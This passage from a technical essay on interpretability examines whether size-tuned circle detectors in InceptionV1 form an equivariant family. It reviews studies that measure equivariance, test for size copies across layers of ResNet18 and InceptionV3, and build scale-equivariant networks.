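Extending the hand-built network to circles would test the derivation about kernel spacing. An experimenter could place the same ring of weights in mixed3a and mixed4a, give the later layer input curves twice as large, and measure how both units respond to drawn rings. Their size tuning curves should have the same shape and peak one octave apart. If they don't, the natural detectors must depend on more than a repeated ring of weights.

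Editing the trained network could test its natural circuits. In an experiment of this kind, Olah reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. For a circle detector, moving the weights from each curve detector to the opposite side of the kernel should make the unit respond most strongly to evolutes. Replacing a large-circle detector's curve weights with those of a small-circle detector, matched by orientation and adjusted for overall strength, should leave its size tuning curve almost unchanged. If the tuning curve shifts or flattens, the two sets of weights are not interchangeable, even if they look alike.

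## Testing whether the copies form an equivariant family

Two circle detectors could have matching weights and tuning curves of the same shape without belonging to an equivariant family. Equivariance concerns the whole family, whose responses have to change in step with the image. A function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*)

for every image *x* and every transformation *g* in a chosen set. The left side is the response to the transformed image. The right side is the response to the original image, rearranged to match the transformation. On the left, *g* moves pixels, and on the right it rearranges activations.

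### How ten curve detectors meet the definition

Olah and colleagues applied the definition to their ten rotated curve detectors. Here *f*(*x*) is a list of ten numbers, the activations of the ten detectors at one position in the image. A turn of 36 degrees about that position should move every number one place along the list, with the last number going to the front. As an illustration, suppose a detector responds with 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the curves of its two neighbours. A curve that suits the third detector gives

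(0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

and after the turn the same curve gives

(0, 0, 0.3, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Ten such turns bring both the image and the list back to where they started. These turns form a group, a set of transformations where any two members combine into another member. Bracketing a longer sequence differently doesn't change the result. One member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. For example, a turn to the left undoes an equal turn to the right.

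Real detectors meet the definition only approximately. Rotating the curve by 18 degrees puts it halfway between the orientations of two detectors, so no reordering of the list describes the result exactly.

### Where size departs from the definition

For size, *f*(*x*) has to list detectors from several layers, all at the same point in the image. Suppose four circle detectors prefer radii of 6, 12, 24 and 48 pixels, and each has a tuning width of one octave, the width Tripp found most often in AlexNet. The table shows each detector's response, as a fraction of its maximum, to a ring and to the same ring at half the size.

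| | Prefers 6 | Prefers 12 | Prefers 24 | Prefers 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of radius 24 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Ring of radius 12 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |

Halving the ring's size makes each detector respond as the next larger one did to the original ring. A factor of two between neighbouring detector sizes is plausible for InceptionV1, because the kernel spacings worked out earlier allow rings with radii of about 5, 10, 17 and 34 pixels.

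The rule breaks down at the ends of the list, a problem that rotation doesn't have because a full turn leads back to the start. The largest detector has no larger neighbour, so the rule can't predict its response to the smaller ring. The missing neighbour would have to prefer a radius of 96 pixels, and a ring that size, with a line a third as thick as its radius, would span the full width of the 224-pixel image. At the other end, a ring of radius 12 shrinks to a radius of 1.5 pixels after three halvings, and none of the four detectors responds to it.

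A missing size in the middle causes a similar problem. If the family had no detector for 24-pixel rings, halving a 48-pixel ring would leave every detector nearly inactive, and strong activity would return only when the ring was halved again.

Shrinking an image also destroys detail. Worrall and Welling (2019) point out in *Deep Scale-spaces* that this loss is irreversible, because the smaller image has too few pixels to hold the fine structure of the original. Keeping only every eighth pixel creates false patterns, and blurring the image first to prevent them removes the detail. Enlarging the result gives a large blurred image. Shrinking therefore has no inverse, but two shrinkings still combine into another. For example, halving an image twice reduces it to a quarter of its width. Worrall and Welling describe such transformations as a semigroup, a set whose members combine as they do in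 a group but need not have inverses.

Enlarging an image also loses information if the frame stays the same size. Doubling a photograph's width and height within a 224-pixel frame keeps only the central quarter of its area.

The lack of inverses does not rule out equivariance, because the formula *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*) does not use the inverse of *g*. Worrall and Welling designed a network that satisfies it for shrinking. Thick rings in the middle of the range also lose little detail when shrunk. For example, a ring of radius 24 with an 8-pixel line becomes a ring of radius 12 with a 4-pixel line, and both are easy to draw.

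The limited range of sizes is the bigger problem. Worrall and Welling's network handles a finite number of sizes, and they acknowledge that this cut-off breaks equivariance overall but preserves it locally. When they tested versions with random weights and eight sizes, the average error stayed below 1% of the response until a unit's receptive field reached the cut-off, then rose steeply.

Circle detectors can therefore be called equivariant in a local sense. Between the smallest and the largest detector, each time the image shrinks by a step that matches their spacing, activity should move to the next smaller detector. Olah and colleagues use the word loosely enough to cover this, since they accept families with holes and with a structure weaker than a group. Measurements are needed to show whether InceptionV1's circle detectors behave this way.

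### Measuring equivariance within a layer

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a map *M* that turns a layer's response to any image into its response to the transformed image:

*φ*(*gx*) ≈ *M φ*(*x*)

where *φ* is the layer's response. If the response contains enough information to reconstruct the image, some map always exists, since one could reconstruct the image, transform it and run the network again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required a simple map. In AlexNet they used an extra layer that moves each feature to its new position and then mixes the channels with small linear filters. They trained it to compensate for the transformation, so that the later layers could classify the image correctly.

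The table gives their results for rescaling and for a quarter turn. The unmodified network misclassifies 43% of ordinary images. A channel counts as roughly invariant if its own response to the original image is nearly enough to predict its response to the transformed one.

| Layer with the map | Error, rescaled | Error, quarter turn | Channels roughly invariant to rescaling | Channels roughly invariant to a quarter turn |
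|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 75% | | |
| Conv1 | 45% | 44% | 99% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 48% | 46% | 27% | 11% |
| Conv3 | 49% | 47% | 77% | 31% |
| Conv4 | 49% | 49% | 98% | 26% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 53% | 98% | 22% |

A linear map thus recovers most of the lost accuracy at every depth. For rescaling, though, the article's text and table are inconsistent. The text describes rescaling by half and reports that the learned map does no better than leaving the features unchanged, while the table gives a factor of 1/√2 and shows a clear improvement.

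The scale factor matters for circles. A detector with one-octave tuning responds at half its maximum to a ring smaller than its preferred size by a factor of √2, but at only 6% of its maximum to a ring half its preferred size. If the scale factor was √2, many of the "invariant" channels may have had only ordinary tolerance to size.

A successful map also doesn't prove that a layer contains copies, because the map can build each transformed feature from many channels. When Lenc and Vedaldi flipped images upside down, their best sparse map used 25 inputs for each feature, but it would need only one if the layer contained exact flipped copies.

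Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, searched for the copies directly. For a channel *c* and a rotation *g*, they calculated

equivariance(*c*, *g*) = max over channels *d* in the same layer of correlation(map of *c* for the rotated image, rotated map of *d* for the original image)

The "map" is the channel's activity at every position. If *d* must be *c* itself, the formula measures invariance instead. Bruintjes and colleagues chose correlation because cosine similarity, the more common choice, tends to be higher in layers with higher average activity. They tested the method on two small networks with handmade filters, one invariant to rotation and one equivariant, and got the correct score for both.

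They then measured six models trained on ImageNet, including Inception-V3, a successor to InceptionV1, using 2,000 images. In the early and middle layers, equivariance to rotation was higher than invariance, so these layers contain rotated copies in separate channels. The two scores were identical for shifts, which makes sense because a convolutional network doesn't need separate channels for different positions. These results are good evidence, from several networks, for the rotated families that Olah and colleagues found by eye.

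Bruintjes and colleagues did not test size. Their method compares maps on identical grids, which they say rules out scaling by factors that aren't whole numbers. Even for doubling, their search would miss a copy in another layer. If a small circle detector is in mixed3a and its larger copy is in mixed4a, searching mixed3a will return a poorer match and a low score, even if the family is perfectly equivariant. A broadly tuned circle detector could also score well without having a copy, because it would match itself before and after the enlargement.

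Some other measures depend on inverses. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) describes a test that shifts a layer's input, undoes the shift in its output and compares the result with the output for the unshifted input. Shrinking can't be undone exactly, so this method would need changing too. The choice of measure is still open. Schlesinger and colleagues proposed another, based on information theory, in October 2026.

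### Searching across layers

The version below extends the search to other layers. It adapts the formula of Bruintjes and colleagues and does not come from a published study. For a channel *c* and an enlargement by a factor *s*,

score(*c*, *s*) = max over layers *m* and channels *d* in *m* of correlation(*c* at *p* in the original image, *d* at *sp* in the enlarged image)

Here *p* is a position in pixels, measured from the point that stays fixed during the enlargement, and the correlation is computed over many positions and images. Worrall and Welling tested their network in a similar way, comparing one level's response to a shrunken image with another level's response to the original. The design of their network determines which levels correspond, whereas in InceptionV1 the right layer has to be found by searching.

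Doubling the image size is convenient for comparing mixed3a with mixed4a, because mixed4a's stride is twice as large. Convolutional layers accept images of any size, so an experimenter can enlarge the image from 224 to 448 pixels without cropping it. Mixed4a then has 28 by 28 positions, which line up one to one with mixed3a's positions for the original image. Mixed3a and mixed3b have the same stride, so for that pair the matching points fall between grid positions and the experimenter has to interpolate. It would be best to start with photographs at least 448 pixels wide and shrink them to make the smaller versions, so that the large versions contain real detail.

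Some of the hundreds of channels will match well by chance, so the experimenter should again use half of the images to choose *d* and the other half to measure the match. If the resulting correlation is no higher than the correlation between *c* and itself at the two sizes, broad tuning may explain it. For a true pair of circle detectors, the correlation should also peak when *s* is close to the ratio of their preferred radii in the ring test.

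Longon's study of ResNet18 comes close to a test of this kind. In ResNet18, the input of each block bypasses the block's layers and joins their output, channel by channel. Channel *c* of the input therefore has a natural partner, channel *c* of the block's output before the sum, and there is no need to search for one. Longon generated an image that excited the channel at the input, cropped it to the central 112 pixels and enlarged it to 224. To pass, a channel had to meet two conditions:

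- the enlarged image excites the partner more than the original image does;
- after the sum, the channel responds about equally, within a factor of 1.5, to the image preferred at the input and the one preferred by the partner.

About 18% of the channels passed in block 2.1 (23 channels) and in block 3.1 (46 channels). Eight more passed in two earlier blocks, and none passed in the others. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024), which used three criteria, also found no such channels in blocks 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1, mostly because those blocks lacked features of different sizes. In one of its examples, which resembles the circle family, channel 15 of block 2.0 prefers small black dots in one place and large ones in another.

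Longon's first condition is weak because any increase in response satisfies it and there is only one enlargement. A partner that preferred some other large pattern might also respond more to the enlarged image. Pairing each channel's input with a different channel's output would show how many pairs pass by chance. The photographs give a little more support. The photographs that excited a channel most at the input never overlapped with those that excited its partner most, while the channel after the sum often responded to a mixture of both. We would expect this from two sizes of one feature, but two unrelated features would give the same result.

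*Size Matters* (2021) found that convolutional networks process images differently depending on the size of the objects in them, but this result is about whole networks, not single detectors. None of these studies followed circle detectors across the layers of InceptionV1.

### Channels, features and blocks

A circle feature may also be spread over several channels, so a search that treats each channel as a detector could miss it. Gorton used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in the first five layers of InceptionV1. Some of the curve features in mixed3b responded most strongly at angles where no neuron did.

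The network may therefore represent a size that is missing from a list of its neurons. For example, if no channel in the circle family prefers a radius of 24 pixels, a combination of channels still might, and a search of single channels would miss it. Gorton described the work as a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count, so it is hard to say how often features cover sizes that no single channel does.

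Gorton's group crosscoder uses mixed3b's activity for an image to predict its activity for all 32 versions of that image (16 rotations and their mirror images). Each feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version. Gorton showed that the blocks of a curve feature match only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also match after half a turn. All the blocks of a circle feature should match, which would confirm that the feature is invariant to rotation but not reveal its preferred size.

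Gorton and Longon both suggested extending the method to scaling, which would require different arithmetic. Rotating a feature moves its blocks around a ring, so every block still has a counterpart, but scaling moves them along a line and leaves those at the end without one. Only the overlapping blocks would be comparable. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a related method that also assumes a cyclic group, in which repeating a transformation eventually leads back to the start.

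The group crosscoder also covers only one layer. Other researchers originally developed crosscoders to match features across layers. An experimenter could therefore train one on several layers and several image sizes at once to look directly for circle features whose copies are in different layers.

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues questioned whether there are separate copies to count at all. Their method, which they call a block-sparse featurizer, learned a single block of 16 directions that responded to drawn curves at every orientation. The overall strength of a block shows how clearly the pattern is present, and the mixture of directions shows which variety it is.

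As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times in each turn. The modes that repeat once, twice and three times accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The once-per-turn mode distinguishes a curve from one facing the opposite way, while the twice-per-turn mode gives the same value for both, as a line detector would.

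Any closed loop can be broken down into modes like these, so the higher modes could have been noise. To check, Fel and colleagues kept the once-per-turn part of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy. The second and third modes then each held only about 0.04% of the variance, so the larger values come from the network's response to curves.

Fel and colleagues concluded that the many separate curve features in a sparse autoencoder are an artifact of the method. They support this with a simulation in which they mixed continuous features of known shape. Block-sparse featurizers recovered between 93% and 97% of each feature's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This shows that sparse autoencoders can break up a continuous feature, but not that the curve detectors of InceptionV1 form one. Block-sparse featurizers are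 also built on the assumption that features can have several dimensions, and single channels aren't an arbitrary unit of analysis, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately.

If size works the same way, the circle detectors in one layer could share a block whose mixture of directions encodes the radius. The number of "copies" would then depend on how finely the method divides the feature. Unlike orientation, radius doesn't return to its starting value as it increases, so the activity should trace an open path instead of a loop.

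The idea is harder to apply to detectors in different layers. A block consists of directions within one layer's activity, so a small circle detector in conv2d2 and a large one in mixed4a cannot belong to the same block unless someone trains the method on both layers together. Each layer might instead have its own continuous range of sizes that overlaps with the next layer's. Repeating the experiment with drawn rings of many radii would test this.

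### A network with rotated copies built in

Olah and colleagues also tested whether the families a network learns on its own resemble families built into it by design. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet and gave half of its neurons 16 rotated copies each, using tied weights. They made the other half invariant to rotation. They reasoned that if the families in InceptionV1 are real, a network that has to use such families should learn similar features.

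In mixed3b, the new network learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve detectors, object boundary detectors, detectors for fur lying in a particular direction, and "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. Olah and colleagues considered this a successful prediction. The prediction was fairly demanding, because the network could have learned something quite different. But they judged the resemblance by eye, and the network classified images very poorly because they had not tried to tune it.

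The experiment tested only rotation. A circle detector would most naturally belong to the invariant half of the network, where nothing forced it to have copies of other sizes. The equivalent test for size would build several sizes of every feature into a network and check whether it learns a family of circle detectors like the one in InceptionV1. Worrall and Welling's network has the right kind of design, but they measured its accuracy and equivariance and did not catalogue the features it learned.

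## What the copies contribute to recognising objects at different sizes

A bicycle wheel might be 40 pixels across in one photograph and 120 in another, and a classifier should recognise the bicycle in both. Circle detectors of several sizes could help if a later unit adds their responses or takes the largest response.

The table shows this calculation for two detectors, one that responds most strongly to a radius of 12 pixels and one to a radius of 24. As in the earlier examples, each has a bell-shaped tuning curve one octave wide.

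| Ring radius (pixels) | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Large detector | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum of the two copies' responses stays nearly level between their preferred sizes, and the range of sizes that give a response of at least 0.5 doubles from one octave to two. The maximum of the two responses drops to half midway between the preferred sizes, so a network that uses the maximum needs more closely spaced copies. Adding also fails if the copies are too far apart. If their preferred radii were 6 and 24 pixels, their responses to a ring of radius 12 pixels would total only 0.13.

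The maximum has an advantage when circles of both sizes appear in the same place, like a tyre and its hubcap, because it barely changes while the sum roughly doubles. But InceptionV1 has no easy way to take a maximum over different channels, since its pooling compares neighbouring positions within a single channel. Any of its convolutions can add channels, so addition is more likely.

Both detectors also have to reach the unit that combines them. A unit in InceptionV1 receives input only from the layer below, so no unit can directly add the small circle detector in mixed3a to the large one in mixed4a. A layer in between would have to pass on the small detector's signal, which a 1 by 1 convolution could do. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* points out that such a network needs both sizes in one layer before the next layer can combine them. This is another reason to check how often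 InceptionV1 has circle detectors of two sizes in the same layer.

### Adding small and large patterns in ResNet18

ResNet18 can avoid this problem because a shortcut around each block adds the block's input to the output of its layers (the main path), channel by channel. If a channel's input responds to a small pattern and its main path responds to a larger version of that pattern, the sum can respond to both.

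In the test described earlier, Longon used an image *a* that excites a channel at the input and an image *b* that excites it on the main path. A channel passed if the main path responded more to *a* when *a* was enlarged, and the output responded about equally to *a* and *b*. The table gives the results for each block.

| Block | Channels | Channels that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9% |
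| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 2% |
| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.0 | 256 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18% |
| 4.0 | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.1 | 512 | 0 | 0% |

The channels that passed in block 3.1 include several for cylinders at particular angles, one for a spotted texture and one for a complex curve. Longon noted that the counts could change from run to run, because feature visualisation starts from random noise.

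The ratio of the output's response to *a* to its response to *b* helps explain why so few channels pass in some blocks. The input passes through almost unchanged when the ratio is high, the main path replaces it when the ratio is low, and the output mixes the two when the ratio is near 1. In the 2024 version of the study, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon found that the main path replaces the input in most channels of blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, which also halve the grid, and in all channels of block 4.1. A channel that replaces its input can't add a small pattern to a large one. When Longon dropped the condition on the ratio, a fair number of channels passed in block 3.0, but only a few in 4.0 and 4.1, where the receptive fields are already close to the size of the image and leave little room for a larger copy.

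The 18% figures are hard to interpret because the output of a channel that passed might respond to both patterns but not to sizes in between, as in the example with radii of 6 and 24 pixels. The 2024 version also had a reverse test, in which image *b* had to excite the input more when shrunk. Longon expected false positives even with this test, which the 2025 version left out.

Both versions also assume that the smaller pattern is at the input, so the counts can't show how often the order is reversed. Longon could count such cases by shrinking image *a* instead of enlarging it and checking whether the main path responds more.

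Longon then tested whether the network relies on the passing channels when objects look larger. Longon fixed these channels at their average activity, so that they carried no information about the particular image, and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs. Before classification, Longon cropped away 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of each photograph's width and height and enlarged what remained. A 50% crop doubles the width and height of every object.

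For comparison, Longon did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen channels that had failed the test, with ten random sets for each block. The measure was

accuracy without the passing channels / accuracy without the random channels

In blocks 2.1 and 3.1, the only two tested, this ratio was lower at every crop than without cropping. It should have stayed the same if the passing channels were no more useful for enlarged objects than for ordinary ones. Longon described the effect as small but consistent, and took it as tentative evidence that these channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes.

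Longon tried to rule out the possibility that the passing channels were simply more useful in general. In block 2.1, the comparison used only random sets that did more damage than the passing channels on uncropped photographs. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the passing channels did.

This selection could produce some of the effect by itself. If a random set does unusually heavy damage to uncropped photographs, that is probably partly because of chance features of those images, and the damage is likely to be less unusual once cropping changes them. The ratio would then fall even if the passing channels had nothing to do with size. Longon could measure this bias by repeating the procedure with another random set in place of the passing channels.

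Cropping removes the edges of the scene and can cut off parts of the object. It also only enlarges objects, so the experiment did not test small ones. As a broader test, Longon proposed training two networks that are identical except that only one has the shortcuts, and comparing how well they cope with changes of size.

Macaque and mouse brains have connections that bypass some visual areas, much as the shortcut bypasses a block. Longon predicts that if these connections carry the smaller copies, size-tolerant neurons should respond sooner to small shapes than to large ones.

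### Reading an object's size from the hidden layers

Two studies of InceptionV3 found that an object's size stays readable almost to the end of the network. Size should become harder to read in deeper layers if most channels added the outputs of detectors of different sizes, because a unit that does this no longer shows which size was present.

In *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020) studied mixed8, a deep layer with 1,280 channels. For each of 220 albatross photographs, they averaged each channel over all positions. They then found the weighted sum of these averages that best predicted the bird's size, defined as the square root of the share of the image its bounding box covers. On new albatross photographs, the prediction reached an R² of 0.84 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing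 the average size.

No single channel was enough for the prediction. With a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, about 40 channels, or 3% of the layer, still gave an R² of 0.84. With 1% of the channels, R² stayed above 0.6.

The same weights also predicted size for other objects, but less accurately. With the penalty, R² was 0.75 for kites, which are also birds, and 0.56 for racing cars. Without it, R² for cars was only 0.09. An unrestricted sum fits 1,280 weights to only 220 photographs, so it picks up details specific to albatrosses. The result for cars therefore depends on restricting the prediction to a few channels, but it suggests that some channels signal size for very different objects.

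Averaging over positions makes size easier to predict, because a larger bird covers more of the grid and raises the average of any bird detector. Andrearczyk and colleagues argued that this can't be the whole explanation, since a bird detector would not predict the size of a car. But a channel that responds to plain background might predict both, because a larger object leaves less background. The layer clearly carries information about size, but that information may not come from families of scaled copies.

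The researchers used photographs in which the objects naturally differed in size. They warned that rescaling a photograph leaves artefacts that can correlate strongly with a layer's responses. The warning applies to Longon's enlarged images and to the search across layers proposed earlier, where a channel could seem to match a larger copy because both respond to these artefacts.

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, tracked size information through the whole network. Using 441 albatross photographs, they fitted a prediction of size to 70% of them and tested it on the rest. As a control, they shuffled the sizes so there was nothing real to learn. Here are their results for some of the layers, averaged over 25 runs.

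| Layer of InceptionV3 | R² for true sizes | R² for shuffled sizes |
|---|---|---|
| mixed0 | −0.72 | −5.75 |
| mixed2 | −3.12 | −20.6 |
| mixed3 | 0.59 | −1.81 |
| mixed6 | 0.79 | −1.62 |
| mixed8 | 0.84 | −0.98 |
| mixed10 | 0.54 | −1.24 |
| Class scores | −0.12 | −3.90 |

Size is easiest to read at mixed8, and most of the information about it is lost between mixed10 and the class scores. Kites and racing cars showed a similar pattern, as did ResNet50, where the best layer was the output of the second-to-last block. InceptionV3 with random weights never scored above 0.08, so the size information comes from training.

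Graziani and colleagues attributed the low scores of the early layers to narrow receptive fields and simple features, but the regression method could also explain them. Mixed1 and mixed2 have 288 channels each, almost as many as the 309 photographs used for fitting, and ordinary regression overfits worst when those two numbers are close. Scores also improve sharply from mixed2 to mixed3, which has 768 channels, when the sizes are shuffled and no layer has any information about them. The early layers may therefore carry more information about size than the table suggests. This matters for the circle family because its detectors are in the early and middle layers of InceptionV1.

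The late peak limits what we can conclude from Longon's result. If the middle blocks of residual networks mostly merged small and large patterns, information about size should start to fade there, but in ResNet50 it remains readable until near the end. The two findings are still compatible, because more than 80% of the channels in each of Longon's blocks failed the test and could carry this information.

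Graziani and colleagues also found that the size of an image affects the network differently from the size of an object in it. They fed the network squares of white noise, which contain no objects, and could predict the width of the square almost perfectly from mixed0. The prediction failed when they left out positions whose receptive fields extended past the border, because it had relied on the padding around the image. The proposed search across layers compares 224-pixel and 448-pixel images, so it also needs to leave out these positions.

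Graziani and colleagues used the size information to estimate the average area of cell nuclei in tissue images, where nucleus size matters to the diagnosis. They cut off InceptionV3 after mixed8 and trained it on this task. The average error was 55 pixels, compared with 82 when they kept the layers up to mixed10.

Photographs with known object sizes would also allow a direct test of the circle detectors, which no published study appears to have carried out. The proposed test follows Olah's experiment with right-facing animal heads. An experimenter would collect photographs of bicycles and cars with wheels of different sizes, silence every circle detector in mixed3a, and record how much accuracy falls for small and for large wheels, then do the same with mixed4a. If detectors of each size help to recognise objects of the matching size, silencing those in mixed3a should reduce accuracy more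 for small wheels, and silencing those in mixed4a should reduce it more for large wheels. Because the large detectors may depend on the small ones, the experimenter would first need to check that the large detectors still respond to drawn rings when the small ones are silenced.

### Sizes missing from training

An ordinary convolutional network has to learn each copy from examples. To see what happens without examples, Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, rescaled the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset to between half and eight times their original size. The images were 112 pixels wide, so digits more than four times the original size could extend past the frame. They trained an ordinary network with eight convolutional layers on 50,000 digits. The table gives the network's average accuracy. Guessing would score about 10%.

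| Sizes in training | Tested on ½ to 1 | Tested on 1 to 4 | Tested on 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 88% | 51% | 12% |
| 2 only | 28% | 80% | 26% |
| 4 only | 11% | 54% | 83% |
| 1 to 4 | 88% | 99% | 74% |

Accuracy fell steeply once a digit differed from the training size by more than a factor of about 1.4. Training on a mixture of sizes prevented this drop only within the range of the mixture. On digits of sizes 4 to 8, the network trained on sizes 1 to 4 did worse than the one trained on size 4 alone. A network that learns to treat a digit at sizes 1 and 2 as the same evidently doesn't learn to recognise it at size 8.

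Jansson and Lindeberg made the network deep enough for its receptive fields to cover large digits, so it could have learned large detectors, but its training images contained no large digits. ImageNet photographs show eyes, wheels and plates at many sizes, so the circle detectors of InceptionV1 probably cover the sizes that are common in those photographs. A different mix of sizes in the training images might produce a different set of detectors. Jang and Tong's finding that blurred training images shift networks towards coarser stripes makes this more plausible.

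Recognising handwritten digits is easy, so Altstidl and colleagues built a harder benchmark with emojis, digits, traffic signs and objects in aerial photographs. Each object was between 17 and 64 pixels wide in an image of 64 by 64 pixels. They compared an ordinary network with eight designs meant to cope with changes of size, training them all on a third of the sizes and testing them on the rest.

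All nine lost accuracy at sizes far from those in training. The drop was generally steeper for smaller objects than for larger ones, though Altstidl and colleagues published the accuracies for individual sizes only as graphs. They suggested that fine patterns are harder for networks to learn, and shrinking an object makes its details finer. If that is right, the circle family may be weaker at its small end.

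### Networks with the copies built in

A designer can build in the copies instead of leaving them to training. Jansson and Lindeberg resized each image to many sizes and ran the same small network on every version. They called each run a scale channel, which is different from the channels of a single layer. They then took the average or the maximum of the class scores from all the runs.

Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, proved that the maximum does not depend on the object's size. Let *φ* be the small network, *x* the image and *S*ₛ the operation that enlarges an image by a factor *s*. The scale channel for *s* then computes *φ*(*S*ₛ*x*). If the object itself grows by a factor *t*, the same channel computes

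*φ*(*S*ₛ*S*ₜ*x*) = *φ*(*S*ₛₜ*x*)

which is what the channel for *st* computed before. The scores move along the list but keep their values, so their maximum stays the same. The proof assumes an endless list of sizes and an image that loses no detail when it shrinks, and a real network has neither.

With 17 scale channels and training only on digits of size 1, the version that averages the scores reached 99% on sizes ½ to 4 and 91% on sizes 4 to 8. A harder test used small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On objects at half the training size, an ordinary network scored about 40% and the scale-channel networks scored more than 70%. At double the training size, the scores were about 30% and about 50%.

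The copies alone aren't enough, as another version of the digit network shows. Like the others, it ran the same small network on every resized image, but it combined the scores using a layer with freely learned weights instead of taking their average or maximum. Trained on size 1, it scored 81%, 49% and 5% on the three ranges, no better than the ordinary network. The copies for other sizes had received no useful examples during training, so training hadn't corrected the weights connecting them to the answer. When trained on sizes 1 to 4, this version reached 99% within that range.

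InceptionV1 also has to learn its combining weights, so even a perfect set of circle detectors would help it recognise wheels at a new size only if the later layers already used circles of that size correctly.

The digit networks also did considerably better when the sizes of neighbouring copies differed by a factor of √2 rather than 2, and reducing the factor to 2^¼ added little. This fits the opening example, in which the maximum response of two detectors that differ in size by a factor of two drops to half between their sizes.

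Enlarging the kernels has much the same effect as shrinking the image, and it allows a network to have several sizes inside every layer. *Just a Matter of Scale?* describes the simplest way, which is to stretch one small grid of weights into larger grids. Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019), in *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, avoided stretching by building each kernel from a fixed set of smooth mathematical patterns:

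kernel at width *σ* = *w*₁*ψ*₁(*σ*) + *w*₂*ψ*₂(*σ*) + …

The network learns only the weights *w*. A formula gives the patterns *ψ* at any width *σ*, so the same weights produce the same kernel at every size. Each layer then has an extra dimension for size, and the network can take the maximum along it.

Sosnovik and colleagues tested the design on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories with few labelled examples. All versions of the design had 11 million parameters, as did the ordinary network used for comparison.

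| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.48% |
| Sizes kept separate in the intermediate layers | 10.83% |
| Maximum over sizes at several intermediate layers | 8.51% |
| Kernels that mix neighbouring sizes | 14.08% |

The copies alone helped slightly, and taking the maximum in intermediate layers helped much more. Mixing neighbouring sizes made the network worse. Sosnovik and colleagues attributed this to errors at the ends of the range, where a neighbour is missing. The circle family is also missing a neighbour at each end.

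An older design gives further evidence that how the copies are combined matters. *Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) proposed parallel columns of layers with rescaled filters, and found that the column for large patterns responded to enlarged ones. But when Sosnovik and colleagues rebuilt this design for STL-10, its error was 11.62%, about the same as the ordinary network's.

STL-10 uses the same range of object sizes for training and testing, so these gains don't show that a network can handle new sizes. On Altstidl and colleagues' benchmark, the design by Sosnovik and colleagues gave uneven results even when training covered every size. It and a closely related design were the best of the nine designs on traffic signs and the worst on emojis. When some sizes were missing from training, a simple ensemble that averages the features of one network run on three sizes of the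 image was among the steadiest on handwritten digits.

Altstidl and colleagues also measured how far four of the designs departed from exact equivariance. On the emojis, designs that departed less tended to be more accurate. But among training runs of the same design, those that departed less were not noticeably more accurate. Some other difference between the designs may therefore explain part of the link.

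*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) adds a module to existing networks to make their responses more consistent when parts of an image change size. The module adjusts for size without needing a copy of every detector. It also improved a trained network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) kept the copies and made the network deeper. Their kernels are weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives, smooth filters that measure how brightness changes across a blurred patch. The width of the blur sets the size of the pattern a kernel responds to. The network multiplies each filter by a power of that width, so the response stays equally strong when the pattern and the kernel grow together.

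The full network has six copies with the same learned weights. Each copy starts with a blur √2 times as wide as the previous one's. Within each copy, the blur also widens by a fixed ratio from layer to layer, so later layers respond to larger patterns by design. Lindeberg introduced networks of this kind in 2022. The new version adds shortcuts like those in ResNet18, which allow it to have 18 layers.

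Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the network at one size and tested it on objects from half to twice that size. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it scored 94.3% at the training size and lost little accuracy at other sizes, with a minor drop for the smallest objects. On CIFAR-10 it scored just over 92% at the training size, about 7 percentage points more than the earlier Gaussian derivative networks. Its lead grew to as much as 12 points for larger objects.

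They also recorded which of the six copies contributed most to each decision on CIFAR-10. When the object doubled in size, the main contribution moved to copies with about twice the blur width. InceptionV1's circle detectors should show the same shift if they form an equivariant family.

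## Why sizes rise with depth, and what that says about feature hierarchies

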